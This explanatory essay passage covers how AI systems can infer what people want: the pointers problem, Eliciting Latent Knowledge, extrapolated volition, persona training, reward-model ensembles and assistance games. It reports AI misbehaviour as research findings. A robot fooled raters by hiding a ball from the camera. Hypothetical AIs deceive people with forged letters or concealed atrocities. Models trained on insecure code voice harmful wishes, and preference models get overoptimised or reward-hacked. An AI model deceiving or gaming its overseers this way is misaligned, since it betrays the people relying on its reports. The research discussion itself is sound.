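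Light optimisation can still help on unfamiliar data. Le and colleagues used their preference models to pick the best of four answers, and the version with the penalty made better choices on both familiar and unfamiliar data. But choosing from four answers is very mild optimisation, so it is unlikely to turn up a rare answer that the model badly overrates.

### Inferring new wants from known ones

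Attributions can still extend to new situations, and people extend them all the time. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never met the man or seen how he behaves around scorpions. He can infer it from other things the cousin presumably wants, such as staying healthy.

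He calls the task of predicting values that a person has never shown in her behaviour the value generalisation problem. Statistics can solve it in some areas. Spotify, for instance, can predict whether someone will like a new band from what similar listeners like. But statistics won't work for an event without precedent. De Font-Reaulx proposes using the links between values instead, because people want many things only as a means to something else:

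value of an outcome = its value for its own sake + the difference it makes to other outcomes the person cares about

In his main example, Miriam wants a flu vaccination because she doesn't want flu. Suppose having flu is worth −100 to her, and she thinks the vaccine would cut her risk from 20% to 5%. The vaccination is then worth −5 − (−20) = 15 to her, even if she gets nothing else from it. A utility function could include the 15 but not the reason. If a new drug made her immune to flu, a system that had only the number could not infer that she no longer wanted the vaccine.

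This could also help with the retired man. If the assistant knows that he likes company because it relieves loneliness, and that he values sleep and time to read, it can infer that 16 hours of visitors would be too much, even without a record of such a day. It would reject model A at 16 hours because A conflicts with other things it knows he wants.

The method has to start from the person's actual reasons, and behaviour may not reveal them. Miriam, for example, may have been vaccinated because her employer insisted. The method also works best when a person's basic values all favour the same choice. Almost anyone would want to avoid an unprecedented catastrophe because it would damage nearly everything they care about. It is harder to infer whether someone would accept a well-paid job on a remote research station, since she may want both the money and time with her friends. The assistant would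 have to know how she weighs one against the other, and she may never have had to choose between them before.

De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what an AI should do when someone wants something because of a false belief, such as a man who smokes because he thinks smoking is harmless.

### Do an AI's concepts have to be like ours?

Extending a person's values to a new case also depends on which cases count as similar. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, studied a learner that receives people's ratings of some actions and has to predict their ratings of others. In a simplified case with two rated actions, its prediction for a new action is

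prediction = s × (first rating + second rating) / (1 + t)

where s is how similar the learner takes the new action to be to each rated one, and t is how similar it takes the rated ones to be to each other.

Suppose someone rates stealing sweets and stealing a pen at −2 each on a scale from −3 to 3, and the similarity between the two actions is t = 0.6. A learner that treats stealing a bicycle as similar to both (s = 0.7) predicts a rating of −1.75. A learner that groups actions by the objects involved might use a lower similarity (s = 0.2) and predict only −0.5 from the same ratings. Wynn and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, prediction errors grow as the learner's similarity judgements diverge from the person's. Misjudging how similar new actions are to old ones does more harm than misjudging how similar the old ones are to each other.

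Wynn and colleagues then collected people's judgements about short descriptions of actions, covering ten aspects of human values such as honesty and fairness. They compared learners that used similarity judgements from various language models. The more a learner's similarity judgements matched people's, the better it generalised to actions it hadn't tried and the fewer harmful actions it took while learning. They describe human-like representations as helpful but not sufficient. Language models whose judgements are more human-like may also be better in other ways, which could explain part of the correlation.

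The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that a classifier can be reliable enough without working like a human mind. An image classifier may tell cats from dogs by features no person would use and still almost never misclassify a photograph. Similarly, an AI whose concept of "harm" differs from ours might still recognise almost every case of harm it meets.

Whether that is enough depends on which cases the AI meets and how thoroughly it searches them. If the retired man's assistant can arrange at most three hours of visitors a day, model A is good enough, regardless of what he would think of 16 hours. If the assistant can arrange visitors for the whole day and chooses the schedule that A rates highest, A's accuracy at 16 hours matters most.

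## What does a person prefer about a situation they cannot understand?

People can have clear preferences about things they can't judge, as long as their own concepts apply to those things. Where their concepts don't apply, there may be no preference for an AI to attribute. The retired man could tell his assistant what he thought of a day with 16 hours of visitors after living through it. Cases are harder when a person couldn't give an answer even afterwards, or would give a wrong one.

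Sometimes the person only lacks facts. The traveller stranded by the storm might choose the night bus because she doesn't know that the road ahead has flooded. If someone tells her, she will take the hotel room. In other cases the person has all the facts but can't work out what follows from them, as with a 900-page contract. She may also lack the concepts. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth suggests that even the idea of genetic engineering might not fit a premodern thinker's picture of the world. A farmer in 1300 would say she wanted a healthy grandchild, but that doesn't tell us whether she would want someone to edit the child's genes.

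### Choosing between proofs that nobody has checked

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased AI model. Many of the proofs came with versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (2026) says OpenAI warned that some of the results without a Lean version could contain issues. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

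Suppose a mathematician wants to build on one of two manuscripts, A and B. Neither has a Lean version, and one contains a fatal error. She certainly prefers the correct one, so if A is correct she has good reason to prefer A. But she can't say that she prefers A, and neither could most other people. She has all the facts, since both texts are public, but she can't work through them in the time she has.

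Experts can't easily settle it for her. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his own field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. His reaction shows that he prefers readable papers, but it doesn't show whether this one is right. A preference model trained on such reactions would learn to favour clear writing, even though this mathematician would probably give up a lot of clarity for a correct proof.

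A computer check helps only if it checks the right thing. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, but the code isn't a good reason to trust the paper.

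Mathematics is still a fairly easy case, because a proof is either correct or not. There is a fact about which manuscript the mathematician has reason to prefer, even if nobody knows it yet. For many other things people care about, it is less clear that such a fact exists.

### The pointers problem

Wentworth explains the difficulty using an idealised person who reasons perfectly and always picks the action with the highest expected utility:

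expected utility of an action = the sum of P(world, given the action) × u(world) over all possible worlds

A "world" here is a description in her own terms, which include people, trees and cars. She infers these things rather than observing them directly. For example, light reaches her eyes, and she infers that a man is smiling at her and is happy. He may be forcing the smile, so she could be wrong about his happiness, which is a latent variable like most of what people value.

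She also cares about how things really are, not just about her estimate of them. Suppose a friend of hers went missing ten years ago. It is worth 10 to her if he is living happily somewhere and 0 if he isn't, and she thinks there is a 30% chance that he is. Her expected utility is 3, but the true value is either 10 or 0, and she may never find out which. An AI could forge a letter from him to persuade her that the chance is 90%. That would raise her expected utility to 9 without bringing about anything she wants.

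In Wentworth's main example, an AI shows a man pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. In some of these worlds, a genocide is quietly taking place in a country he rarely hears about. He would much prefer the worlds without it, but most of the pictures don't show the genocide because the AI doesn't know it matters to him, so he ranks the worlds where it happens about as highly as the others. Now and then a picture of a news broadcast shows a mass grave, and he ranks that world low. All his rankings fit the hypothesis that he dislikes seeing mass graves in the news. An AI that acted on this hypothesis would keep the killing out of the news instead of preventing it.

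The AI could instead describe the actions it might take and ask him to rank them. This would work if he could predict all the consequences of each action. But he can't think through that many, some of his beliefs about the world are wrong, and some actions may involve things he has no concept of.

His choices reveal even less about how much he cares for people he will never meet. Suppose his utility is his family's happiness plus w times a stranger's happiness, where w is how much he cares about the stranger. One action would give his family 5 and another would give them 2, and the stranger's happiness is 3 either way. The difference between the two actions is

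(5 + 3w) − (2 + 3w) = 3

The w cancels out, so he makes the same choice however much or little he cares about the stranger, even if he doesn't know she exists. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof depended on the possibility that people are irrational, but here the observer can't infer w from the man's choices even if it knows he is perfectly rational. This does no harm as long as nothing anyone does for him affects the stranger. But an AI that managed a country's food imports might affect her a lot, and it would then need to know w. People do say that they care about strangers, which is useful evidence, but few could say how much they care.

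In the cases so far, the person's concepts have referred to something real. Wentworth then asks what an AI should do for someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts. If there are no ghosts, the AI can't make them happier. Convincing him that they are happy wouldn't satisfy his preference either, because he wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are.

The example shows a conflict between two claims that both seem true. People's values are about the actual world, but the things they value belong to their own picture of the world, which may include things that don't exist. Defining values in terms of particles doesn't resolve the conflict, because people had values long before anyone knew about quantum fields. The resulting question, which Wentworth calls the pointers problem, is which things in the world, or in an AI's model of it, correspond to the variables in a person's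 model, and what it means for them to correspond.

The question seems easy when the preference is about trees, because "tree" is a natural abstraction. In harder cases, the AI has no good option. It can use the person's model of the world, which designers can't choose, but it will then make bad predictions wherever that model is wrong. It can instead use its own model, which designers can improve, but the things the person cares about may not appear in it.

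### Whose account of depression?

The alignment researcher Abram Demski distinguishes several problems that readers had treated as one under this name. People may lack the processing power to evaluate what they value, and their behaviour may fit many different values. An AI may also use different concepts to describe the world than the people it is trying to help, which Demski takes to be Wentworth's main concern.

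He illustrates the difference with depression. People talk about it as one hidden condition that causes poor sleep, tiredness and low mood. Many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. Demski imagines people who want to eliminate depression but can't hold this more detailed account in their heads, and an AI that understands how all the problems interact but has no single variable for depression. The AI shouldn't try to convince them that depression is gone. It also shouldn't adopt their cruder account, because that would make it worse at helping them.

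Wentworth suggests treating this as a translation problem, in which the AI looks for the closest match between the two accounts. Demski objects that there may be no good match, and that an AI shouldn't simply act on the least bad one. He would start from what the people themselves would count as a better account. For example, you might trust a psychiatrist with an outstanding research record to judge how depressed you are better than you can. People could similarly come to believe that an AI's estimates follow the real level of depression more closely than their own, and Demski wants AIs to use models that people would trust in this way. The AI should aim to match the real level rather than people's estimates, because it could match their estimates by fooling them.

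This proposal lets an AI help with things people can't follow in detail, but it depends on people judging well whom to trust. The mismatch between OpenAI's Lean proof and its paper shows that even careful people can trust something because of evidence that doesn't apply to it.

Demski also considers a higher-stakes version of the ghost example, in which nearly everyone in a society justifies honesty and hard work by saying that these virtues please the ghosts of their ancestors. An AI might perfectly predict how these people would react if they learned that there were no ghosts. But they might not trust their own reaction and might want to think carefully about what a good one would be, so the prediction wouldn't settle what they want.

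One reader replied that people who believe in ghosts mostly value things that wouldn't really depend on ghosts, such as their families' safety. Another pointed out that someone who lights incense for ghosts may also do it to fit in, or because he likes incense. If so, an AI can still serve some of his preferences even if there are no ghosts, though it has to decide which of his reasons count.

### Reporting the truth or a person's opinion

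An AI could detect a genocide and still not report it when asked. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault and uses a detailed internal model of the vault to predict what its camera will show. To find out whether the diamond is safe, the owners train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions using that internal model. They train it on cases where they are confident of the answer.

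The reporter could learn to translate the information represented in the AI into an answer. It could also learn to predict what a person watching the camera would believe and answer with that.

| What happened | Answer from translating what the AI knows | Answer from predicting a person's belief |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in plain view | It is there | It is there |
| A thief carries it off in front of the camera | It is gone | It is gone |
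| A thief takes it and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera | It is gone | It is there |

The two methods agree on every case that people judge correctly, so training on those cases can't favour the honest one. If a photograph fools the owners when they label a case, training favours the method that predicts their beliefs. Attributed preferences have the same ambiguity. If someone asks a system which of two worlds the man with the pictures would prefer, it could report the one that is better by his standards or the one he would pick from the pictures, and these differ when the pictures hide a genocide.

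*Some thoughts on human abstractions* (2023) gives a reason to expect language models to learn people's judgements in such cases rather than the truth. A good fake can fool a person who is checking whether something is a tree. Predicting what she will do next depends much more on what she thinks she is looking at than on whether it is really a tree. The writer used to hope that language models would learn human values from the human writing they read, so that developers would only need to point to those values, but now thinks that the concept most useful for predicting people also covers convincing fakes. Asking the model in plain English for what is "actually" true doesn't help much, because the model still has to interpret "actually".

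Something like this happened in an early experiment on learning from human feedback by Christiano and colleagues. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner recalls that raters tried to train a robot to pick up a ball, but it put its hand between the ball and the camera, which fooled them.

A good predictor has to keep track of real trees as well as people's opinions about them, since a fake tree won't grow or drop its leaves. The model may therefore represent the truth somewhere, in a form that is easy to translate. Much of the essay writer's remaining hope depends on this possibility, but the writer also expects the concepts of more capable AIs to differ more from human ones.

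The writer credits Collin Burns with an argument that the honest method can at least be specified briefly. Suppose people had the right answers to many questions they can't judge, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. If wrong methods answered at random, each yes-or-no answer would eliminate about half of those remaining, so 30 answers could pick out one method from about a billion. But a method that can be specified briefly may still be very hard for a network to learn.

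Proofs checked by computer programs such as Lean now supply some of those answers. But these programs also extend what people can judge, so a reporter that predicted the beliefs of someone with a proof checker would pass the same tests. There is also no comparable tool for checking whether a stranger is happy.

How much this matters depends partly on what the AI does with the concept. A reader of the essay suggested that people's ordinary concepts might work well enough for an AI that doesn't optimise very hard, even though people can be fooled into misapplying them. The writer found this plausible and said the worry was about systems far more capable than people.

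### What would she want if she knew everything?

If the AI knows that the diamond is gone, it can tell the owners. It can't do the same when they could never understand the explanation. Philosophers have long proposed that what a person wants in such cases is what she would want if she were fully informed. Peter Railton's 1986 version of the proposal relies on what she would want her actual self to want if she were fully informed and rational. For example, a fully informed person doesn't need a map, but she would want her actual self to carry one.

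Yudkowsky adapted the idea for AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. The AI would then act on the wishes that most of these improved people shared.

This works well when only facts are missing. The man with the pictures would reject the hidden genocide as soon as he learned about it, so an AI can confidently attribute that preference to him even though his rankings never showed it. The manuscripts are also a clear case, since the mathematician would find the error if she had enough time. The approach works less well when learning the relevant facts would change the person judging them.

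David Sobel argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that comparing two lives requires knowing what each is like from the inside, and that no one can hold all of this knowledge at once. For example, an Amish person's experience of her life may depend partly on not knowing what other ways of life are like, so someone who knew them all vividly couldn't experience her life as she does. Sobel also doubts that someone could judge anything reliably after living each life in turn, forgetting it before starting the next, and recovering all the memories at the end.

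In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati argues that how someone responds to a fact depends on what kind of person she is. A timid woman and a bold one could learn the same things about a polar expedition and find different parts of it important. The timid woman would have to change a great deal to appreciate every life open to her, and it is then unclear why the changed woman's judgment should have any authority for the original one.

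L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) discusses choices such as whether to have a child. Someone who has never had one can't know what it will be like for her, whatever other parents tell her, and having a child may change what she cares about. She might end up equally glad whichever she chose. An AI that tried to predict what she would want once she knew what it was like would have to decide whether to use the preferences she would have as a parent or the ones she would have if she stayed childless.

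*Some thoughts on human abstractions* raises a similar doubt about ordinary concepts. People can improve their idea of a tree by studying biology, and one could define a real tree as whatever they would call a tree after studying for long enough. But they might never settle on an answer, settle on a wrong one, or take far too long.

Even a modest idealisation might not settle what a person prefers. The farmer in 1300 could give a better answer about her grandchild without living every possible life, and she might simply want to learn some biology first. But there are many honest ways to teach her. One teacher might begin with the children who die of inherited diseases, and another with governments that sterilised people they thought unfit. Even if she heard both lessons, her conclusion might depend on which came first. Yudkowsky allowed for this to some extent, since he wanted the AI to take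 account of how uncertain its extrapolation was. That gives the AI a reason to be cautious in her case, but it doesn't establish what she prefers.

### Is there a preference to find?

Steiner doubts that a person has one set of true values. He thinks that outside a preference's domain of validity, where reasonable models of the person disagree, there is nothing further to discover about what she prefers. He argues that even knowing the exact state of her brain wouldn't single out one of the models. He says these strange situations contain no "indescribable heavenworld", by which he seems to mean a world that is wonderful in ways people could never explain. He thinks the whole idea of human preferences breaks down there, and he considers that bad in itself.

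Armstrong has proposed a related hypothesis, that there are no indescribable hellworlds. If a world would be terrible for people, it should be possible to explain what is wrong with it in terms that would make them reject it. If he is right, people's preferences against terrible worlds extend to worlds they couldn't understand without help.

The hidden genocide fits the hypothesis, since one sentence would make the man reject that world. But that sentence can be hard to find. The error that led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts was a wrong sign, which is easy to point to once someone has noticed it. Later in October, OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof, which Hindustan Times says the company has kept private. A similar error in that proof could take far longer to find. Demski doubts that the hypothesis is true in the form that would be most useful. He thinks people with enough time to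 reflect might recognise important features of a world even if no debate of practical length could establish them.

A reader of Steiner's essay objected that the future is always different from the past, especially if AIs invent new technologies, so sometimes every option is unfamiliar. People nevertheless form preferences about new things and generally trust the preferences they will have later, because they have little choice. Steiner answered that if someone had chosen a situation because his evaluations there would be strange, he wouldn't trust those evaluations. The reader agreed about situations chosen that way.

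Steiner can accept that the man prefers the world without the hidden genocide, because any reasonable model of him would include that preference. The farmer is a better test of Steiner's view. If she would approve of gene editing after one honest explanation and be horrified after another, "what she would want if she understood" doesn't identify a single preference. An AI might correctly predict both responses, and there could still be no further fact about which one shows what she really wants. Steiner's answer seems right in that case, but it would be much less convincing if nearly every honest explanation led her to the same view.

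### Would a language model's character grow wiser in the way people would?

If people can't say what they would want on reflection, perhaps an AI that resembles a good person could reflect for them. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah at Anthropic describe today's chat assistants in roughly these terms. They argue that a language model first learns to simulate many characters by predicting what people write, and that further training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant.

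Some of Marks and colleagues' evidence comes from experiments in which developers trained models to write insecure code. The models then expressed a wish to harm people, even in conversations unrelated to code. This broader change didn't occur when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Both results make sense if training teaches the model what sort of character would give such answers, since writing insecure code is a sign of malice only if nobody asked for it. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is.

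The Assistant draws heavily on human writing, so one might hope that a much wiser version of it would value what people would value on reflection. In *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026), Bostock argues against this, while accepting for the sake of argument that the account is roughly true. The training data contains no real example of an AI far more intelligent than people, so the model would have to extrapolate. Bostock uses invented words to illustrate the problem, asking what a virtuous assistant from 2026 would think about "plorking" humanity's "greenge" as opposed to "warthing" it. Nothing in the character's past answers that, so the answer would depend on whatever training had made the model more intelligent, which would probably include a lot of programming and mathematics. Bostock sees no reason why this training should develop the character's values the way people would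 develop their own if they chose how to grow.

A footnote describes how people might work out what they prefer about a situation they cannot yet understand. Suppose a drug greatly increased intelligence. You could take it and compare your thoughts with your old diaries, then stop taking it and see whether you still agreed with what you thought while on it. Your friends could tell you whether your values seemed different, and with a cure for ageing you could spend thousands of years thinking about what you wanted.

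One reader replied that people who raised their intelligence would have no model to follow either. Nobody has met a kind and vastly intelligent human, so they would also be extrapolating, and the result would depend on the method they used. Selecting embryos seems fairly safe but can raise intelligence only so much, while altering brains directly might have some of the same problems as training an AI. The reader thought it unfair to compare a specific way of training AIs with an unspecified ideal for humans.

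This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that people would reliably grow wiser, but it doesn't show that an AI would arrive at the same values as they would. Bostock compares the two processes to firing a paintball at a wall in the dark and later shooting an arrow at the same wall, which will most likely miss the paint. This comparison assumes a single patch of paint. If what people would endorse depends on which drug they took and which arguments they heard first, there are many patches. The arrow is then more likely to hit one, but a hit means less because it matches only one of the many sets of values people might endorse.

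Another reader doubted that a character's values would change much as the model became more capable. This reader expected the motives that developers reinforce to mostly persist, so an Assistant that really cares about people would keep caring, and one that only appears to care was never safe. Bostock answered that models trained to reason at length are already doing something other than simulating a character, and that this training strengthens whatever solves the problem, whether or not it resembles human thought.

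Some novels portray kind superintelligences, such as the AIs that run the society in Iain Banks's Culture books. But a model trained on these books learns how human authors imagine such a mind, and a real one may behave quite differently.

Nobody can yet compare an AI's extrapolation with what people would endorse after thousands of years of thought. Researchers could run a smaller test by training a language model only on text written before 1800 and asking it what people of that time would come to think about slavery or votes for women. They could then compare its answers with what later generations concluded. Even a good match would be only modest evidence, because views on those questions changed through wars, money and politics as well as reflection.

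## How should an AI act where its models of a person disagree?

An AI has to act even when reasonable models of a person disagree about what she wants, and its choice will depend on how it combines the models. The table applies four ways of combining ratings to Steiner's ten models of someone's taste in food. It shows the combined ratings for the strange meal that the tenth model rated so highly and for two other meals.

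| | Familiar meal (all ten models: 9) | New recipe (nine: 10, one: 1) | Strange meal (nine: 2, one: 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9 | 9.1 | 101.8 |
| Median | 9 | 10 | 2 |
| Minimum | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 9 | 6.4 | −197.6 |

An AI that serves the meal with the highest figure will choose the strange meal if it uses the mean and the new recipe if it uses the median. With either of the other two rules, it will choose the familiar meal.

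### Averaging or caution?

Averaging is right if exactly one of the ten models is true and all ten are equally likely. The strange meal then has a 90% chance of being 7 points worse than the familiar one and a 10% chance of being 991 points better, for an expected gain of 92.8 points. An AI might well doubt that any meal deserves 1,000 on a ten-point scale, but the strange meal still has the higher expected rating unless the tenth model has less than about a 0.7% chance of being true.

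Steiner rejects the premise because he doubts that any one model of a person is the true one. If none is, the average isn't an estimate of anything. On this view, the rating of 1,000 is more like the reading of a wind gauge in winds it wasn't built for than a sign that there is a 10% chance of a wonderful meal.

This removes the argument for averaging, but Steiner needs a further claim to support caution. He thinks people would rather an AI didn't act on one model of them that gives an enormous score when other reasonable models give confused results. Someone who believes people have true values can also favour caution, because an AI will rarely know each model's probability of being right accurately enough to correct for Goodhart's law.

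*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes that a preference model give each answer a distribution of possible scores. For training, the paper reduces that distribution to one score, either by Bayesian averaging over the uncertainty or by planning for an unfavourable distribution close to the model's own.

Each cautious rule also makes mistakes of its own:

- The median ignores a minority however strong its objection. If only the tenth model includes the person's nut allergy, and it rates the new recipe at −1,000, the median is still 10.
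- The minimum gives every model a veto, so an AI that consults more models will reject more meals.
- Subtracting the standard deviation penalises good surprises as well as bad ones. Every model might rate a meal at least as highly as the familiar one, with nine giving it 9 and the tenth 1,000, yet it would score −189.

Taking the minimum also requires the models to share a common scale. A preference model's scores have no fixed zero point, so one model might score every answer 50 points lower than the others. The minimum would then always be that model's score, so the AI would follow that model alone. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, dealt with this by training each model to keep the sum of its scores for the two answers in each pair close to zero. The mean doesn't have this problem, because adding a constant to one model's scores changes every answer's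 mean by the same amount.

### What an instruction is evidence of

Suppose the traveller once told her assistant to spend as little as possible. She was thinking of ordinary weekdays, when she could sleep at home. On the night of the storm, the cheapest option is to sleep on a bench at the station.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a stated goal as evidence about what its author wanted in the settings she had in mind. They assume that people are noisily rational when they choose a goal to state:

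P(stated goal, given true goal) ∝ exp(b × true value of the behaviour that the stated goal produces in the original setting)

Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true goal. "Spend little" and "spend little, but never leave me outdoors overnight" would have led to the same bookings on every weekday, so her instruction doesn't favour either. The assistant should remain as unsure as before about what she would pay for a bed.

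Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in Lavaland, a simulated grid where a robot has to reach a target. The designer wrote the goal for maps with 70% dirt and 30% grass, rewarding the robot for reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass. The test maps also contained 5% lava, which the designer had never considered. A robot that took the goal literally would drive through the lava if that was the shortest route. A robot using inverse reward design inferred that the goal contained no information about lava, then chose the route with the best result assuming lava had its worst plausible value.

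The robot needed both steps, being unsure about the lava's value and planning for the worst. Suppose each move loses the robot 1 point, and it can take a 4-move route across one square of lava or an 8-move route around it. If entering the lava might be worth −10, 0 or 10 points, with equal probability, the short route is worth −4 on average and the long one −8. A robot that plans for the average will therefore cross the lava, even though it is unsure about it. A robot that plans for the worst will go around, because the short route could be worth as little as −14.

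The method avoided lava reliably when the robot could see what type each square was. It also worked in a harder version, where the robot received only 50 raw measurements of each square and the designer's goal was a formula based on them. It did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no category for lava and could label it a target, which hid the difference that the robot needed to be cautious about.

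Planning for the worst also needs a reference point, and the choice of reference point can change the decision even when the AI's beliefs about the person stay the same. Suppose the night bus would be 6 points better for a traveller than the hotel if her appointment matters most to her, and 4 points worse if sleep does. If her assistant counts the hotel as 0, the worst value for the bus is −4, so it books the hotel. If it counts the bus as 0, the worst value for the hotel is −6, so it books the bus.

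A robot that scores its current position as 0 will stay there when it is very unsure. Staying put is harmless on a patch of dirt, but on the night of the storm, someone else will take the last hotel room while the assistant does nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results in Lavaland by comparing each route with typical behaviour on the original maps, but they expect the right comparison to depend on the situation.

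### Penalising disagreement between preference models

With language models, researchers can penalise answers on which several preference models disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five such models on the same comparisons from different random starting points. They used a larger preference model in place of people, as Gao and colleagues did, and mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between raters. They then picked the best of up to 12,500 answers.

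Heavy selection by the mean of the five scores eventually made the answers worse, but selection by the minimum score, or by the mean minus a multiple of the variance, did not. In reinforcement learning, these two more cautious rules reduced the problem but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single preference model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced the quality of the answers.

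Eisenstein and colleagues used comparisons by real people and got less encouraging results. They trained 25 preference models for each task, all about equally accurate on familiar data. But two models built on separately trained language models disagreed more than half the time about which of the same 16 answers was best. Combining five such models gave better answers than using one, as judged by larger AI models, but didn't help with errors that all five shared. For example, about 8% of the answers in the training data were laid out as lists, but a language model trained against the combined score used lists in around 50% of its answers, because the preference models wrongly treated lists as a sign of quality.

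Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why disagreement doesn't reveal such errors. Suppose each of J models makes an error that all of them share plus an independent error of its own. Then

variance of the average's error = variance of the shared error + (variance of the individual errors / J)

expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J × variance of the individual errors

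Take two groups of five models:

| | Variance of shared error | Variance of individual errors | Disagreement | Variance of the average's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models that err together | 4 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 4.02 |
| Models that err separately | 0 | 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 |

The models in the lower row disagree 40 times as much, but their average is far more accurate. If every model overrates lists by 3 points, the scores are the same as if lists really were 3 points better and the models were right, so no analysis of the scores alone can detect the shared error. Detecting it requires outside evidence, which could come from asking people or checking the answers.

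The choice of rule for combining the scores may also matter less than one would expect. Afrin and Shihab used five judging models to pick from 32 attempted answers to each of 120 school maths problems. Averaging the judges' scores picked a correct answer 10% of the time, and no other rule did detectably better. This is a weak test, because the model writing the answers solved only about 3% of the problems. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained against a group of evaluators improved at first, but with longer training its maths accuracy fell even as its combined score kept rising.

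An AI has good reason to be careful when its models of a person disagree strongly, but their agreement is only weak evidence that it is safe to go ahead.

### Asking the person

If the traveller's phone had been working, her assistant could have asked her. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a type of model also called an assistance game, gives the assistant a reason to ask because the assistant starts out unsure of her utility function.

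If the bus is equally likely to be 6 points better for her than the hotel or 4 points worse, booking it without asking has an expected gain over the hotel of 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1. If the assistant asks first and she answers correctly, she gets the bus only when it is better, so the expected gain is 0.5 × 6 = 3. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2017) shows more generally that a machine unsure what a rational person wants does at least as well by letting her decide, even if she decides to switch it off.

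If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, the expected gain from asking falls to 3 − 5e, so asking is better than just booking the bus only when e is below 0.4. Asking is useless if she can't understand the question and would be equally likely to say yes whether or not the bus suited her, because by Bayes' rule her answer wouldn't change the assistant's beliefs. The mathematician with two unchecked manuscripts is in this position, so an AI would learn almost nothing by asking her which one is correct.

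An assistant also asks only while it is unsure. The assistant that offered coffee and cocoa became confident after a single choice, so it would have no reason to ask again even if it was wrong.

How an assistant asks can matter as much as whether it asks. People who chose a safe bet over a long shot often put a higher price on the long shot, so "Which would you like?" and "How much would you pay for each?" might point the assistant towards different options. It could ask both questions and treat conflicting answers as a sign that the person has no settled preference. That wouldn't tell it what to do, but it is better than taking the first answer as the truth. A system trained to win approval may also learn to word its questions so that people state the preferences that are easiest to satisfy.

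### Choosing what to ask about

People can judge only a tiny fraction of the comparisons a preference model will make, so developers need to find the ones it is likely to get wrong. In October 2026, Formenti and colleagues proposed finding them with a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. A language model called the Leader answers a prompt, and a second, the Follower, reads that answer and writes an alternative. Five preference models then compare the two answers. Training rewards the Follower when the five disagree and the Leader when they agree, so the Leader learns to write answers that are hard to exploit while the Follower looks for remaining weaknesses.

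The method relies on disagreement being a sign of error, which it was to a moderate degree in tests by Formenti and colleagues. They sorted new comparisons by how much the five models disagreed. The models' average prediction was right 92.0% of the time in the tenth with the least disagreement and 59.4% of the time in the tenth with the most. But between a comparison the models got wrong and one they got right, the wrong one has more disagreement only 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

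They then flagged every comparison with more disagreement than 90% of those written by untrained players.

| | Untrained players | Trained players |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons flagged | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Comparisons flagged where the preference models were wrong | 4.4% | 9.6% |
| All comparisons where the preference models were wrong | 34.3% | 19.4% |

Training more than doubled the share of comparisons that were both flagged and wrong. But the untrained players' comparisons contained more errors overall, and roughly 44% of their flagged comparisons were wrong, compared with 30% for the trained players. If human judgements are scarce and text is easy to generate, a developer might find more errors per judgement by generating many comparisons with untrained models and showing people only the flagged ones.

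The method missed about half of the errors in the trained players' comparisons, including any on which all five models were confidently wrong. The experiments used small models, and another language model decided which answers were better, so nobody has yet tested the method against human preferences. Formenti and colleagues also have not shown that correcting the errors makes a preference model more reliable.

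### Helping the person judge

An AI can sometimes help a person answer a question that she can't answer alone. Steiner gives the example of trainers who reward dolphins for each piece of litter they bring. The dolphins learn to tear litter into smaller pieces, but the trainers can solve this by inspecting the whole pool before giving a reward. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, he generalises this to making an AI's evaluation harder to fake than to pass honestly. He expects this approach to work while people understand what the AI is doing, and to fail dramatically when they don't.

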